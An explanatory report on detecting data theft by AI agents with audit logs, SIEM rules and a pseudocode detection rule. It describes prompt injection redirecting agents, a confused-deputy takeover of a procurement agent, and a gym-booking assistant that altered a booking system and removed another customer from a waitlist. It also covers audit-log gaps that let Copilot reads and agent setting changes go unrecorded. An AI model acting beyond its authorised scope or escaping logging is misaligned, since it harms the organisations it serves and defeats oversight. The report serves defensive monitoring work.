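# Detecting data theft by AI agents with audit logs and SIEM rules

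## How an AI agent can leak data, and what a SIEM does about it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, using credentials that an organisation has issued to it. Companies and public bodies use agents to sort support tickets, approve purchases and move files between databases, which often requires access to data worth stealing. If an agent sends data somewhere it should not go, the first evidence may be an entry in an audit log, a time-stamped record of who did what to which resource. Security teams feed these logs into a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from many sources, runs detection rules on them and raises alerts. Some rules check the hour, destination and volume of data transfers.

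### Credentials and tool calls

A language model on its own only produces text. In an agent, ordinary software reads that text. When the text contains a request to use a tool (a "tool call"), such as querying a database, reading a mailbox or uploading a file, the software executes the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five foreign counterparts, lists other parts that many agents have: outside data sources, memory, planning workflows, and "triggers", which are conditions that start an agent without a person asking. Some agents also start sub-agents to handle parts of a task.

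Most useful tools require a sign-in, so the agent holds a key, token or password. For example, an agent might be asked to send last month's invoices to an accountant. The model requests the invoices. The database checks that the token is genuine (authentication) and that the account may read the table (authorisation), then returns the rows. The model then requests an upload, and the file-sharing service runs its own checks on the agent's account before accepting the file. None of these checks covers the purpose of the request, so the same calls would also succeed if a thief had supplied the instruction.

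An agent's transfers are usually authorised in the sense that the systems involved permitted them, regardless of what the owner wanted. In *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep*, a post for the SIEM vendor Splunk, Sharad separates three easily confused questions: who or what acted (identity), whether the action was permissible (authorisation), and whether anyone expected it. Detection has to address the third.

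Broad permissions widen the gap. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners cite a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They also describe systems that check an agent's permissions only once, at start-up, and keep relying on the result after circumstances change. They advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. An organisation that followed this advice strictly would expose little data to theft through its agents, but it would also lose many of the uses people buy agents for.

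### A finance agent at two in the morning

In an invented example, a company runs a finance agent that starts at 02:00 every weekday, gathers payment records and sends about 410 MB to three known destinations. One night it sends 2,000 MB to a fourth. The credentials are valid and every system involved permits the transfer. The log shows the agent's account, the time, the volume and the destination address.

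Several quite different events could lie behind that entry.

Data theft by an insider, a person who misuses legitimate access, can look like theft by an AI agent. A clerk who knows the password to the agent's account could sign in with it and copy the ledger by hand. An agent's actions can also look like a person's. Some agents work under the account of the person they serve, so a download by the clerk and a download by the clerk's agent can leave the same name in the log.

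An insider can also leave the work to the agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners sketch a case in which an organisation lets an agent install software patches and gives it broad write access for the purpose. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and, while it is at it, to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow both. The employee could not have deleted those logs directly. In the finance example, the equivalent is a polite request to include the full customer file in tonight's run. (The patching story carries a second lesson for anyone who relies on logs, and the agencies draw it: keep agents where they cannot write to the logs at all.)

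A compromised agent acts for someone other than its owner, through injected instructions, stolen credentials or altered code. Prompt injection, which is specific to language models, is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as instructions. For example, a phishing email can carry such text to an agent that monitors a mailbox. Someone with stolen credentials can sign in as the agent even when it isn't running. In the agencies' hypothetical scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow, acquires the agent's excessive privileges, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The attack requires no unusual techniques and follows a pattern security engineers call a "confused deputy", in which a trusted program uses its powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. Because everything happens under a trusted identity, the audit logs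 look legitimate and detection comes late.

Finally, the agent may act out of scope, taking actions its owner did not authorise without any outsider controlling it. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a small case from Australia in which an assistant told to book gym classes changed the booking system so it could reserve beyond the permitted period, and removed another customer from a waiting list. A finance agent told to make sure the auditors have everything they need might upload the entire ledger to a file-sharing site, putting it outside the company even though nobody stole it.

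Each case calls for a different response. A dishonest clerk is a matter for managers and perhaps the police. A compromised agent needs new keys, and someone has to find the text or code that redirected it. An out-of-scope agent needs a narrower task and narrower permissions. An investigator can't tell which response to begin with from a record of the transfer alone, which is one reason to keep prompts and tool calls as well, as the agencies recommend.

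### Data that leaves and data that only moves

In this report, exfiltration means moving data out of an organisation's control without authorisation. Lateral data movement means moving data between systems inside the organisation without authorisation, often to collect it before exfiltrating it.

Published definitions of exfiltration differ on whether data must leave the network. OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), a glossary entry, repeats the wording of the US standards body NIST, "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". On a literal reading, that would include a copy from one internal database to another. MITRE, which maintains a catalogue of attack techniques, describes exfiltration as stealing data from a network and treats collection as a separate, earlier stage. The narrower definition is more practical for defenders because data that has only moved internally is still recoverable.

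The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Defending against data exfiltration threats* (2023) divides a typical theft into phases. The attacker finds and collects the data, which may involve moving across the victim's systems. The attacker then prepares the data, for instance by compressing or encrypting it, transfers it out, and in some cases removes the traces. The finance agent, for example, might copy the payroll table into its own working folder on Monday night and send the folder to the fourth destination on Tuesday night. An alert on Monday's copy, which is lateral data movement, would give the company a day to stop the rest of the theft. The Canadian centre describes detection during exfiltration, in this case Tuesday's upload, as possibly the last line of defence.

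An agent can easily move data between internal systems. In security writing, "lateral movement" usually means that an attacker breaks into one machine after another. An agent with access to both the payroll system and the shared drive can copy data between them without breaking into anything, so an alarm that depends on signs of a break-in would miss it. The copy would be recorded as evidence only if the company logs internal copies as well as outbound ones.

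### The parts of a detection rule

NIST's *Security Information and Event Management (SIEM) Tool* defines a SIEM as an application that gathers security data from a system's components and presents it through a single interface. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) adds that a well-configured SIEM also analyses the logs by applying rules, filters and a baseline of ordinary activity, and runs queries regularly or whenever an analyst needs one.

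A detection rule is a saved query with a condition on the result. It has six parts. The source is the log to search, and the filter selects the relevant entries. The grouping determines which entries the SIEM counts together, and the time window limits how far apart in time they can be. The threshold is the level that triggers the rule, and the output is what the SIEM does when that happens, normally sending an alert. SIEM Rules' *Writing advanced Sigma rules* gives a standard example that catches someone guessing a password. The example uses Sigma, a text format for rules that engineers can convert into different SIEMs' query languages. The table shows that rule next to an invented one for the finance agent.

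| Part | Password guessing | The finance agent's transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Windows security log | Audit logs of the storage and file-transfer services |
| Filter | Failed sign-ins | Completed transfers to outside addresses |
| Grouping | User name and domain | Account under which the agent signs in |
| Time window | 5 minutes | 24 hours |
| Threshold | 10 or more events | More than 1,000 MB in total |
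| Output | Alert: possible password guessing | Alert with agent, volume and destination |

Because the rule groups failures by account, a single account has to fail ten times to set it off. Otherwise, ten employees who each mistyped a password once in the same five minutes would trigger it. The threshold is a matter of judgement. Sekoia, another SIEM vendor, gives an example of the same kind of rule with a threshold of more than five failures in five minutes. The lower threshold catches attackers who guess more slowly, but also more people who have forgotten their passwords. Alerts about those people are false positives, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that large numbers of them produce "alert fatigue", where analysts miss real alerts or respond to them late.

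The password rule counts events, but a 2,000 MB upload can be a single event, so a rule about transfer volume has to add up bytes. A rule about destinations has to count distinct values, which SIEMs can also do. Datadog's rule editor, for example, lets an engineer search an audit trail, count the unique values of a chosen field over a time frame, and group the result. Some rules are limited by the length of their time window. Sekoia's documentation gives 24 hours as the current maximum for its correlation rules, so they cannot add up all the bytes taken in a theft that lasts a week.

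### Fixed limits, learned baselines and content inspection

The 1,000 MB limit in the table is a fixed rule, meaning that an engineer chose the number and it stays the same until someone changes it. Such a rule is easy to understand and test, but one number suits few agents. A backup agent might exceed 1,000 MB in its first minute of work, while an agent that answers support tickets could leak every customer's address without coming near the limit.

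The alternative is to learn the limit from the data. A baseline is a statistical description of an identity's normal behaviour, based on its own past or that of its peers. UEBA (user and entity behaviour analytics) is software that scores people, machines and agents by how far they depart from a baseline. UEBA gives the backup agent and the ticket agent separate limits, without anyone having to set them by hand.

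Sharad argues that the methods security teams already apply to insiders are enough for agents, but he concedes that choosing a baseline is difficult. Agents work at machine speed, so a baseline built for people will produce many false positives, and one built for ordinary automation may miss the anomaly. His post announces training sessions at a Splunk conference and gives no detection rates, so it is better evidence of how practitioners frame the problem than of how well the methods work. The national agencies, which have no commercial interest, also recommend anomaly detection with "rules or behavioural baselines". They caution that detection models, which learn what normal behaviour looks like, may take quite some time to flag an impostor who signs in with a trusted agent's stolen identity.

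Data loss prevention (DLP) inspects the content of a file or message for, say, card numbers or a "confidential" label, and can block the transfer. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends it at every point where data enters or leaves, but notes that encryption easily defeats controls that search for particular strings. DLP would also struggle with the finance agent, because its ordinary nightly files are presumably full of account numbers, so a match would mean very little. A rule based on transfer size and destination can still detect 2,000 MB going to an unfamiliar address when the files are encrypted, but it cannot distinguish the company ledger from 2,000 MB of harmless photographs.

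### The three transfer rules

The transfer rules are three rules of this content-blind kind:

- The off-hours rule raises an alert when an identity moves a large amount of data outside its usual hours.
- The new-destination rule raises an alert when an identity sends data to a destination it has not used before.
- The volume-baseline rule raises an alert when an identity moves much more data than its baseline predicts.

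That night, the new-destination rule fires because the finance agent has never sent anything to the fourth address. The volume-baseline rule also fires, since 2,000 MB is nearly five times the usual 410 MB. The off-hours rule does not fire if it follows the agent's own schedule, because this agent always works at 02:00. If the company defined off-hours as the time when its offices are closed, the rule would fire. But it would also have fired on every other weekday night since the agent went into service, and the analysts would probably have muted it by now.

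An analyst who opens the two alerts still has to consider a harmless explanation. For example, the finance department may have hired a new auditor who asked for the whole year's records. That transfer would look the same in the log, and the quickest way to find out may be to call the finance department.

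## What the audit logs record about an agent

The transfer rules need the identity behind a transfer, the time, the number of bytes and the destination. Few logs hold all four. When the finance agent runs each night, the company's directory records a sign-in, the storage service records which files the agent's account read, and the firewall records the number of bytes sent and the destination address. An engineer has to know which of these logs the company collects and how to match entries from the same transfer across them.

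### Six kinds of log

Every log in the table records a time, so the off-hours rule can use any of them that also gives a volume.

| Log source | Actor, and person acted for | Object | Bytes or rows | Destination | Use in the transfer rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in and identity logs | Account, and whether it belongs to an agent | Service signed in to | No | No | All three, to identify the agent |
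| Cloud data-access logs | Account, sometimes with the delegation behind it | File, table or bucket | On some services | For some copies and exports | Off-hours and volume-baseline |
| Business-application logs | User, sometimes also the agent | Document, message or record | Rarely | Recipient of a message or share | New-destination |
| Network flow and proxy logs | Machine, and on some proxies the user | Web address at most | Yes | Yes | All three |
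| Endpoint logs | Local user and program | Local file | Sometimes | Remote address | New-destination, and linking a program to a network flow |
| The agent's own record | Agent, and often the person who asked | Tool and its arguments | Rarely | Only if it appears in the arguments | Explaining an alert |

Sign-in logs are mainly useful for separating agents from people. They can't trigger a transfer rule on their own, because signing in moves no business data. Microsoft has added a property called `agentType` to Entra ID, the directory where its customers keep their accounts. Any value other than `notAgentic` means that an agent was involved, and the value distinguishes between a template for agents, a running agent, and a user account made for an agent. A second property, `blueprintId`, links a running agent to its template. Agents that share a template probably do similar work, so the volume-baseline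 rule can compare them with each other.

An agent can sign in with its own permissions or with a user's delegated ones, so its sign-ins may appear in any of four Entra logs. Microsoft notes that the classic sign-in log covers only interactive sign-ins by users. In Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, the guide *Control 3.9* warns that agents' sign-ins can be stored in a different table from users' sign-ins. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* adds that existing alert rules do not recognise the new `agentType` values. A company could therefore collect every entry and still have alert rules that miss its agents' sign-ins.

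Cloud data-access logs record calls that read or change stored data. The forum post *principalEmail missing from PERMISSION_DENIED storage.objects.get logs* includes a sample entry from Google's storage service, with the caller's email address, the permission used, the bucket and the object. The Cloud Security Alliance has criticised Google for recording several kinds of access, including reading a file and downloading one, under a single event called "Object Get". An engineer therefore can't count downloads from the event name alone.

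Microsoft 365 Copilot has an unusually detailed audit record for a business application. According to Microsoft, each record shows the user, the time, the application and any agent involved. It also lists the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed, with their sensitivity labels, and flags any resource in which Microsoft's software detected a prompt injection. The record has a field for message size, but Microsoft does not currently use it, so a rule could count the files that Copilot opened for someone but not the bytes it returned.

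When a user opens a file through Copilot, the audit log records a `CopilotInteraction` event instead of the usual `FileAccessed` event, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. A rule written before Copilot that counts only `FileAccessed` events would miss those reads. An unsigned blog post on trackr.live, *Detecting Agentic Browser Exfiltration in the M365 Audit Stream*, claims that material fetched through connectors to outside products such as Jira is recorded in another field. The post offers no test data, but a security team can check the claim against its own logs in a few minutes.

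Network flow logs are the most direct record of how much data was sent and where. A flow record gives the two addresses, the ports, the bytes sent each way and the start and end times, but it doesn't identify a file or a user. A web proxy log adds the site's name and, if the proxy requires a sign-in, the user's name. If the finance agent runs on a company server, the flow log will show 2,000 MB going to the fourth address. If it runs in a vendor's cloud, its traffic may never cross the company's network, and the company then depends on whatever logs the vendor supplies.

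Endpoint logs come from software on the laptop or server and can connect a network flow to the program that opened it. This matters most for coding agents, which run on employees' machines under the employees' accounts. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) describes how the Defender sensor can collect data through interfaces that an agent's vendor provides, and can inspect the agent's network requests where no such interface exists. The supported agents include Claude Code and Codex CLI.

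The agent's own record contains the prompts and tool calls. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom agents, logs separate events for the request, each tool call and the answer. In Microsoft's sample events, a user asks a support agent about the weather in Seattle. The tool event gives the agent's ID, the user's account and network address, the name of the weather tool, the location passed to it and the times. For the finance agent, the equivalent event might show an upload tool with the fourth address among its arguments, and the request event would show whether anyone had asked for the upload. But Microsoft redacts sensitive data from these fields and truncates long ones, so the address could be missing.

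The agent's own record is less useful for measuring a transfer. According to Microsoft's documentation, Sentinel's table for agent events has columns for the actor, the agent, the tool and the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes), but none for bytes transferred or an outside destination. Its `_BilledSize` column gives the size of the log record in bytes, not the size of the transfer. Microsoft's separate Sentinel table for Copilot has no transfer volume either.

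### One transfer under three identities

Attribution means working out which agent made a transfer and for whom. Suppose a clerk, R. Patel, asked the finance agent to send the ledger to the fourth destination. The table shows invented, simplified entries that a file-transfer service might write for that event, depending on how the agent signs in.

| How the agent signs in | Time | Actor | Acted for | Object | Volume | Destination |
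|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With its own identity | 02:14 | finance-agent | r.patel | ledger.csv | 2,000 MB | 203.0.113.40 |
| Under its user's identity | 02:14 | r.patel | (empty) | ledger.csv | 2,000 MB | 203.0.113.40 |
| With a credential that many agents share | 02:14 | automation-svc | (empty) | ledger.csv | 2,000 MB | 203.0.113.40 |

An agent with its own identity has its own history of hours, destinations and volumes, which all three rules can use. Google Cloud distinguishes the user's identity, the identity of an agent acting on its own authority, and a delegated identity that combines the two when the agent acts for a person. The first row of the table requires a log that records both the user and the agent. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes the per-agent identity as "tied to the lifecycle of the agent", so an agent that the company deletes and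 rebuilds would presumably have a new identity with no baseline.

When the agent works under Patel's account, the log entry names only Patel, and the rules compare the transfer with a mixture of Patel's habits and the agent's. Because Patel works by day and the agent works at night, the account seems to have no off-hours. To identify the agent, an investigator would have to match the time and user to entries in another log, such as the endpoint log or the agent's own record. Copilot's audit records avoid part of this problem because they have fields for both the user and the agent. However, they cover only activity inside Copilot, and a mail server that receives a message from an agent may record only the user.

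A shared credential hides both the agent and the person, and it weakens detection rules. If ten agents that together move 20,000 MB a night share one account, an extra 2,000 MB raises the total by only 10%, which few volume rules would flag. The agents also share a destination history, so a rule that flags new destinations would miss the finance agent sending the ledger to an address that the marketing agent uses every week.

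Some logs make it possible to trace an action to an individual agent. Google Cloud's audit entries have fields for the key the caller signed in with and the chain of delegation. If agents share an account but each has its own key, the key's name can tell them apart. The security company Mitiga describes tracing impersonated accounts through the entry Google writes when one identity generates an access token for another. Such tracing works well enough when an analyst has an hour to investigate one transfer, but a rule that runs on every transfer is much simpler if each agent has its own identity.

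### What is off by default, costs extra or is in preview

Google Cloud does not record most data access unless the customer turns on data-access logging, because the logs can be very large, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*. The exception is BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, where this logging is always on. A customer who has never changed the settings would have a record of the finance agent querying a BigQuery table but not of it reading the same figures from a storage bucket. *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* lists data-access logs as chargeable, whereas logs of administrative changes are free and always on. Customers must also turn on data-access logs for Google's Model Context Protocol servers, which use a common way of connecting agents to tools. Google's exfiltration detectors for agents, which are in preview, depend on the same family of logs, according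 to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview*.

Separate identities for agents are only partly available. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* announced that they were generally available on Agent Runtime, Google Cloud's service for hosting custom agents, but in preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The component that handles credentials when an agent acts for a user was also in preview.

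Microsoft instead charges by product and licence. Its standard audit service includes records of Copilot interactions, which need no further setup once a customer has turned auditing on. For other companies' AI applications, Microsoft charges by the number of records, and logging begins only after the customer enables billing. Getting Copilot's records into Sentinel takes another step, for which *The Microsoft Copilot Data Connector for Microsoft Sentinel* (Lowe, 2026) announced a connector in public preview in February. Microsoft charges for the data the connector brings in. *Control 4.11*, a guide to Sentinel last checked in June 2026, still listed the connector as a preview. Microsoft also lists a Sentinel connector for compliance events from Anthropic's Claude.

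According to Scalzi, a customer may need the Agent 365 add-on or Microsoft's E7 licence to see custom agents in Defender. In November 2026, Defender's monitoring of agents on employees' machines was in preview and worked only on the beta channel. Scalzi advises trying it on a few devices first. A company that relies on coding agents would therefore have to either run beta security software or have very little record of what those agents do locally.

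GitHub's coding agents can export traces of their model calls and tool use, but only after the customer enables the export, according to GitHub's *OpenTelemetry for agent monitoring*.

### Entries that never reached the log

Even a log that is switched on can omit events. On 4 July 2025, while testing a product that reads the audit log, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log showing that it had opened the file. He found that a user could also cause the omission deliberately with an ordinary request. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told him that it would release a full fix on 17 August and did not plan to inform customers. Pistachio says that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

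Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reported on 22 August that the records again included file details. Korman argued that any organisation using Copilot before the fix probably has an incomplete log. He inferred this from how easily the omission occurred and had no count of lost entries. If a SIEM learned its baseline for files opened through Copilot before the fix, that baseline would have been too low, and the fix could have looked like a jump in activity.

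A later case concerned changes to agents and not access to files. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) tested whether Microsoft recorded the administrative actions that its documentation listed. In August and September 2025 four kinds were missing:

- changes to an agent's sign-in requirements
- changes to the logging of its conversations
- sharing the agent with other users
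- publishing a new version

Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users and switched off its conversation log without creating an audit entry for either change. Microsoft fixed all four gaps by October. In November, entries for the first two actions were missing again, and in March 2026 Datadog still found those actions recorded only some of the time. Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the fault. Datadog sells a SIEM, so it has an interest in such findings, but it published a dated account of the exchange, and customers can repeat its test by performing each action, waiting 24 hours and searching for the entry.

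Microsoft documents three omissions by design in the telemetry of Copilot Studio agents. It captures nothing from sessions in which the user has not signed in, agents that serve several organisations, or agents whose names are longer than 42 characters. A company could easily exceed that limit by accident with a name like "Accounts payable reconciliation assistant (EMEA)". Comparing the agents the company has deployed with those that appear in the SIEM would reveal all three omissions.

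Records of how administrators manage agents are also recent and incomplete. According to Microsoft's *MC1169075* (2025), the Microsoft 365 admin centre began logging these actions by default only between late October and mid-November 2025. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* describes a test of the feature in which entries appeared only for agents built in Copilot Studio. For other agents, an analyst may find a change in behaviour but no record of who altered the agent.

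The gaps in Google's audit logs mostly affect public files and browser downloads. The logs do not track access to storage objects that anyone may read. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*, entries for some browser downloads by signed-in users omit the user's email address and network address. The new-destination and volume-baseline rules group transfers by identity, so they cannot group entries that lack one. An engineer can still count these entries separately and investigate a sudden rise.

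### How long logs last and who can change them

Topedia gives the retention period for Microsoft's audit data as up to 180 days, or 365 with an E5 licence. Half a year is long enough to learn the finance agent's normal nightly activity, but too short to cover work it does once a year. If the agent sends the auditors a full set of accounts each January, a 180-day log holds nothing from the previous January, and the volume-baseline rule would treat the transfer as unprecedented. A company that discovers a theft eight months late may also have no log entries left to investigate. Copying the logs to the SIEM or an archive solves both problems but requires extra storage.

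Logs are reliable evidence only if the people and agents they describe cannot change them. Google's customers cannot switch off the log of administrative actions, but an administrator can switch off data-access logging. According to Microsoft's *Agent 365 observability concepts*, the server rejects telemetry if the agent ID in it doesn't match the agent that signed in to send it. This should stop one agent from writing entries in another's name, but it doesn't show that an agent has reported everything. An agent with altered code, for example, could leave out a tool call. Logs from the storage service or the network are better evidence of a transfer because they don't depend on the agent to report it.

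A SIEM can also watch for changes to logging itself. Datadog's ready-made rule *Microsoft 365 Copilot Studio Application Insights logging modified* raises an alert when someone changes an agent's conversation-log settings. The rule presumably relies on the event that Datadog's researchers found Microsoft recording inconsistently, so a company would benefit from adding a simpler alert for when an agent that normally produces entries every night produces none.

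### Common formats, and which logs to collect first

Products give the same fact different names, which makes it hard to write one rule that covers several products. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about running software, has conventions for generative AI that define common names for an agent's ID, the operation and the tool. Copilot Studio's events follow these conventions. They make agents' records easier to compare, but a byte count will still be missing if the product never collected it.

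The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework covers security events more broadly. It has standard fields for the actor, the two ends of a network connection and the bytes sent in each direction, so it fits the transfer rules better. A company can use OpenTelemetry to record the agent's steps and the security schema to record the resulting traffic.

Sentinel has its own common format, and the part that covers agents was at version 0.1.0 in Microsoft's reference. The field for the ID of the agent that started an event is recommended, but the fields for the human actor are optional. A product's logs can therefore comply fully with the format without showing an analyst whom the agent was working for.

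Few organisations can afford to send every log to a SIEM. In May 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the US agency CISA and partner agencies published *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, which advises practitioners on which logs to send first. It covers logs from endpoint detection tools, Windows and Linux systems, network devices and cloud platforms. These are general priorities for catching intruders, so a company has to decide where its AI agents' records rank among them.

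For the finance agent, the file-transfer and network logs should come first, because they record the size and destination of each transfer. Sign-in logs come next, because they tie the transfers to the agent, followed by data-access logs for the payment records. Prompts and tool calls are of little use in the rules' calculations, take up a lot of space and may contain personal data. The company could keep them in cheaper storage and search them when an alert comes in.

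## How the SIEM turns log entries into an alert

In the running example, the finance agent finishes uploading 2,000 MB to the fourth destination at 02:14. The file-transfer service and the company's firewall each write a log entry. The SIEM has to collect both entries, split them into fields, convert the fields to a common format, match the entries to an agent and add context about the data and the destination. Then it can run a rule and raise an alert. A fault at any step can prevent the alert, and some of these faults produce no error message.

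### Collection, parsing and common fields

Some products send log entries to the SIEM one by one, while others write them in batches to files that the SIEM collects later. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* puts the average delay for CloudTrail, Amazon's cloud audit log, at about five minutes, without guaranteeing it. The entries in CloudTrail's files are in no particular order, according to AWS's *CloudTrail concepts*, so the SIEM has to sort them by time before an analyst can tell whether the agent read the ledger before or after the upload. If a connector loses access to a log, entries stop arriving, which can look like a lack of activity.

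Parsing splits a raw entry into named fields and gives each field a type, such as text or number. Cloudflare warns that if the type set for a column in Sentinel doesn't match the data, Sentinel stores the entry but leaves that column empty. A rule that alerts on transfers over 1,000 MB would miss a transfer whose byte count is empty.

The SIEM then converts each product's field names to common ones. For example, Cloudflare's *Sentinel*, a guide to connecting Cloudflare to Microsoft Sentinel, explains that the connector renames `ClientIP` to `SrcIpAddr`. A rule written with the old name may cause an error, or it may run normally and never match anything.

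A vendor can cause the same problem by renaming a field. If an update to the file-transfer service changes `bytes_sent` to `bytes_out`, the SIEM's converter still looks up `bytes_sent` and leaves the common volume field empty. The volume rule then adds up the empty fields, gets zero and finishes without an error, however much the agent uploads.

### Matching the entries to an agent and adding context

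The file-transfer entry names the account `finance-agent`, but the firewall entry has only the address of the server on which the agent runs. To connect them, the SIEM needs an inventory that lists each agent's accounts, keys and servers, along with the person responsible for it. It can then combine both entries with other company records. The result might look like this:

| Field | Value | Source |
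|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:14 | Both logs |
| Account | finance-agent | File-transfer log |
| Server | 10.0.4.17 | Firewall log |
| Volume | 2,000 MB | Both logs |
| Destination | 203.0.113.40 | Both logs |
| Agent | Finance agent | Agent inventory |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable | Agent inventory |
| Data sensitivity | Confidential | Label on the ledger file |
| Approved destination | No | List of the agent's three destinations |
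| Within schedule | Yes, weekdays from 02:00 | Job scheduler |

The inventory has to stay current. If the agent moves to a new server and nobody updates its entry, the SIEM can't match uploads from that server to the agent. If another program takes over the old server, the SIEM may attribute that program's traffic to the agent. *AI Agents Are Exceeding Permissions at Scale* (Kale, 2026) recommends giving every agent account a consistent prefix or label so that queries can pick agents out, and cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not distinguish agents' activity from people's.

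Context distinguishes theft from approved work of the same size. *Threat Detection for AI Starts Outside the Model*, a post by Narasimhan and Ramanathan for the SIEM vendor Securonix, gives the example of a large upload that could be exfiltration or an approved data-science project. But context can also wrongly suppress an alert. If a list of approved recipients still includes a contractor who left last year, uploads to that contractor won't trigger an alert. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of Sigma rules, points out that adding an entry to a list of exceptions changes which records a rule matches but not the structure of its condition. A reviewer who checks only the structure would miss the change.

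### A rule that joins two logs

The following pseudocode combines the data-access log, which identifies the files, with the firewall log, which gives the upload's size and destination. The limits it uses are invented for the example.

```
every 60 minutes:

    uploads = firewall entries from the last 24 hours
              where the destination is outside the company
              and the entry belongs to a known agent

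    for each agent and destination in uploads:

        total = sum of the bytes sent

        reads = data-access entries for the same agent
                from the 60 minutes before any of these uploads
                where the data has a "confidential" label

        if total is more than 1,000 MB
        and there is at least one entry in reads
        and the destination is not on the agent's approved list
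        and this agent and destination had no alert
            in the last 24 hours:

            raise an alert with the agent, its owner,
            the destination, the total and the files read
```

On a normal night, the finance agent sends 410 MB to approved destinations, so the rule doesn't raise an alert. The 2,000 MB upload meets all four conditions. Without the last condition, the rule would raise the same alert every hour for a day.

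The alert doesn't prove that the agent sent the files it had read, because it could have read the ledger and then uploaded something else. The rule also depends on the labels. If the agent had copied the ledger into its working folder the day before and the copy had lost its label, the rule might not find a confidential read.

According to *ARuleCon* (2026), a paper on converting rules between SIEMs, rules in different query languages have similar parts, but the same logic can behave differently because products vary in how they treat fields, text and time. A company that moves this rule to another SIEM should test it again, even if the converted version looks right.

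### Rules that fail without an alarm

Broken rules are common. BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (2025) reported on a study by the security vendor CardinalOps of more than 13,000 detection rules in hundreds of working SIEMs. On average, 13% of the rules could never trigger because of problems such as misconfigured data sources and missing fields. CardinalOps profits from worry about broken rules, but it examined the rules themselves instead of relying on engineers' opinions of them.

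Some failures are easy to find. If a scheduled rule in Sentinel fails, Sentinel retries the same time window up to five times and then skips it, according to Microsoft's *Monitor the health and audit the integrity of your analytics rules*. After repeated permanent failures, for example because someone deleted a table or changed the rule's permissions, Sentinel turns the rule off and adds "AUTO DISABLED" to the start of its name, according to Microsoft's troubleshooting guide. An engineer who sorts the rules by name will see it near the top.

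The renamed byte field is harder to spot because Sentinel's health log records "Success" when a rule runs but does not reach its alert threshold. A volume rule whose byte count is always zero would have the same status as a working rule on a night when little data is transferred.

Engineers also change rules often. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026) found that about 56% of the rules it studied had their detection logic revised at least once. Any rule revision or log source update can introduce a fault. Narasimhan and Ramanathan recommend performing a known action and checking that the expected entry appears. An engineer could go further and have the finance agent send 1,100 MB of dummy data labeled confidential to a company-owned test address outside the network. If no alert arrives, the engineer can check each step of the pipeline in turn.

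### Scheduled and streaming rules

The pseudocode is a scheduled query, which searches stored entries at fixed intervals. This makes it easier to add up a day's transfers or combine logs. A streaming rule checks each entry as it arrives, so it gives a faster alert when a single entry, such as one large upload to an unapproved address, is suspicious enough on its own.

Microsoft's *Handle ingestion delay in scheduled analytics rules* explains that scheduled queries can miss entries that arrive late. Suppose a simpler rule for the finance agent runs at 23 minutes past each hour and searches for entries with timestamps in the previous 60 minutes. The upload's timestamp is 02:14, but the entry reaches the SIEM at 02:24, too late for the 02:23 run. The 03:23 run covers only 02:23 to 03:23, so it misses the entry too, and the rule never produces an alert for the upload.

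Microsoft's solution is to extend the search by the length of the delay, here to 70 minutes, and to count only entries that arrived in the last 60 minutes. The longer search includes the late entry, and the limit on arrival time prevents duplicate alerts. A rule that joins two logs has to allow for the delay of each one. The pseudocode rule avoids this particular gap by searching 24 hours of entries on every run.

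In LogScale, a log-search product, alerts that filter individual entries handle these delays automatically, according to LogScale's *FAQ*. Alerts that aggregate entries need the same care as scheduled searches.

Sentinel's "near-real-time" rules, a compromise between the two designs, are queries that run every minute and select entries by arrival time. Microsoft says they have a built-in delay of two minutes, compared with five for ordinary scheduled rules, and limits each customer to 50 of them. It now recommends a newer type of rule, custom detections, which it says has no limit on real-time detections. A company limited to 50 fast rules might use one to detect large uploads by agents and check daily totals with an hourly query.

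### Single events and whole sessions

An agent's steps can each look harmless when an analyst sees them separately. A session record groups them in order. For the finance agent, it might contain the following:

- 02:00: the schedule starts the agent.
- 02:02: the agent reads a message from an outside supplier.
- 02:04: it reads the whole ledger, which it doesn't normally need.
- 02:11: it starts an upload to the fourth destination.

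Because the message came just before the change in behaviour, prompt injection is a reasonable first thing to check. If the alert covered only the upload, the analyst would have no reason to open the message.

*Exabeam Agent Behavior Analytics* (Chelmo, 2026) argues that agents behave "like workflows, not events", so rules that cover single events or short windows miss patterns of misuse. Exabeam sells software that groups events into sessions, and the paper gives no detection rates. Still, the sequence of events in a session is useful for an investigation even if the software detects nothing by itself.

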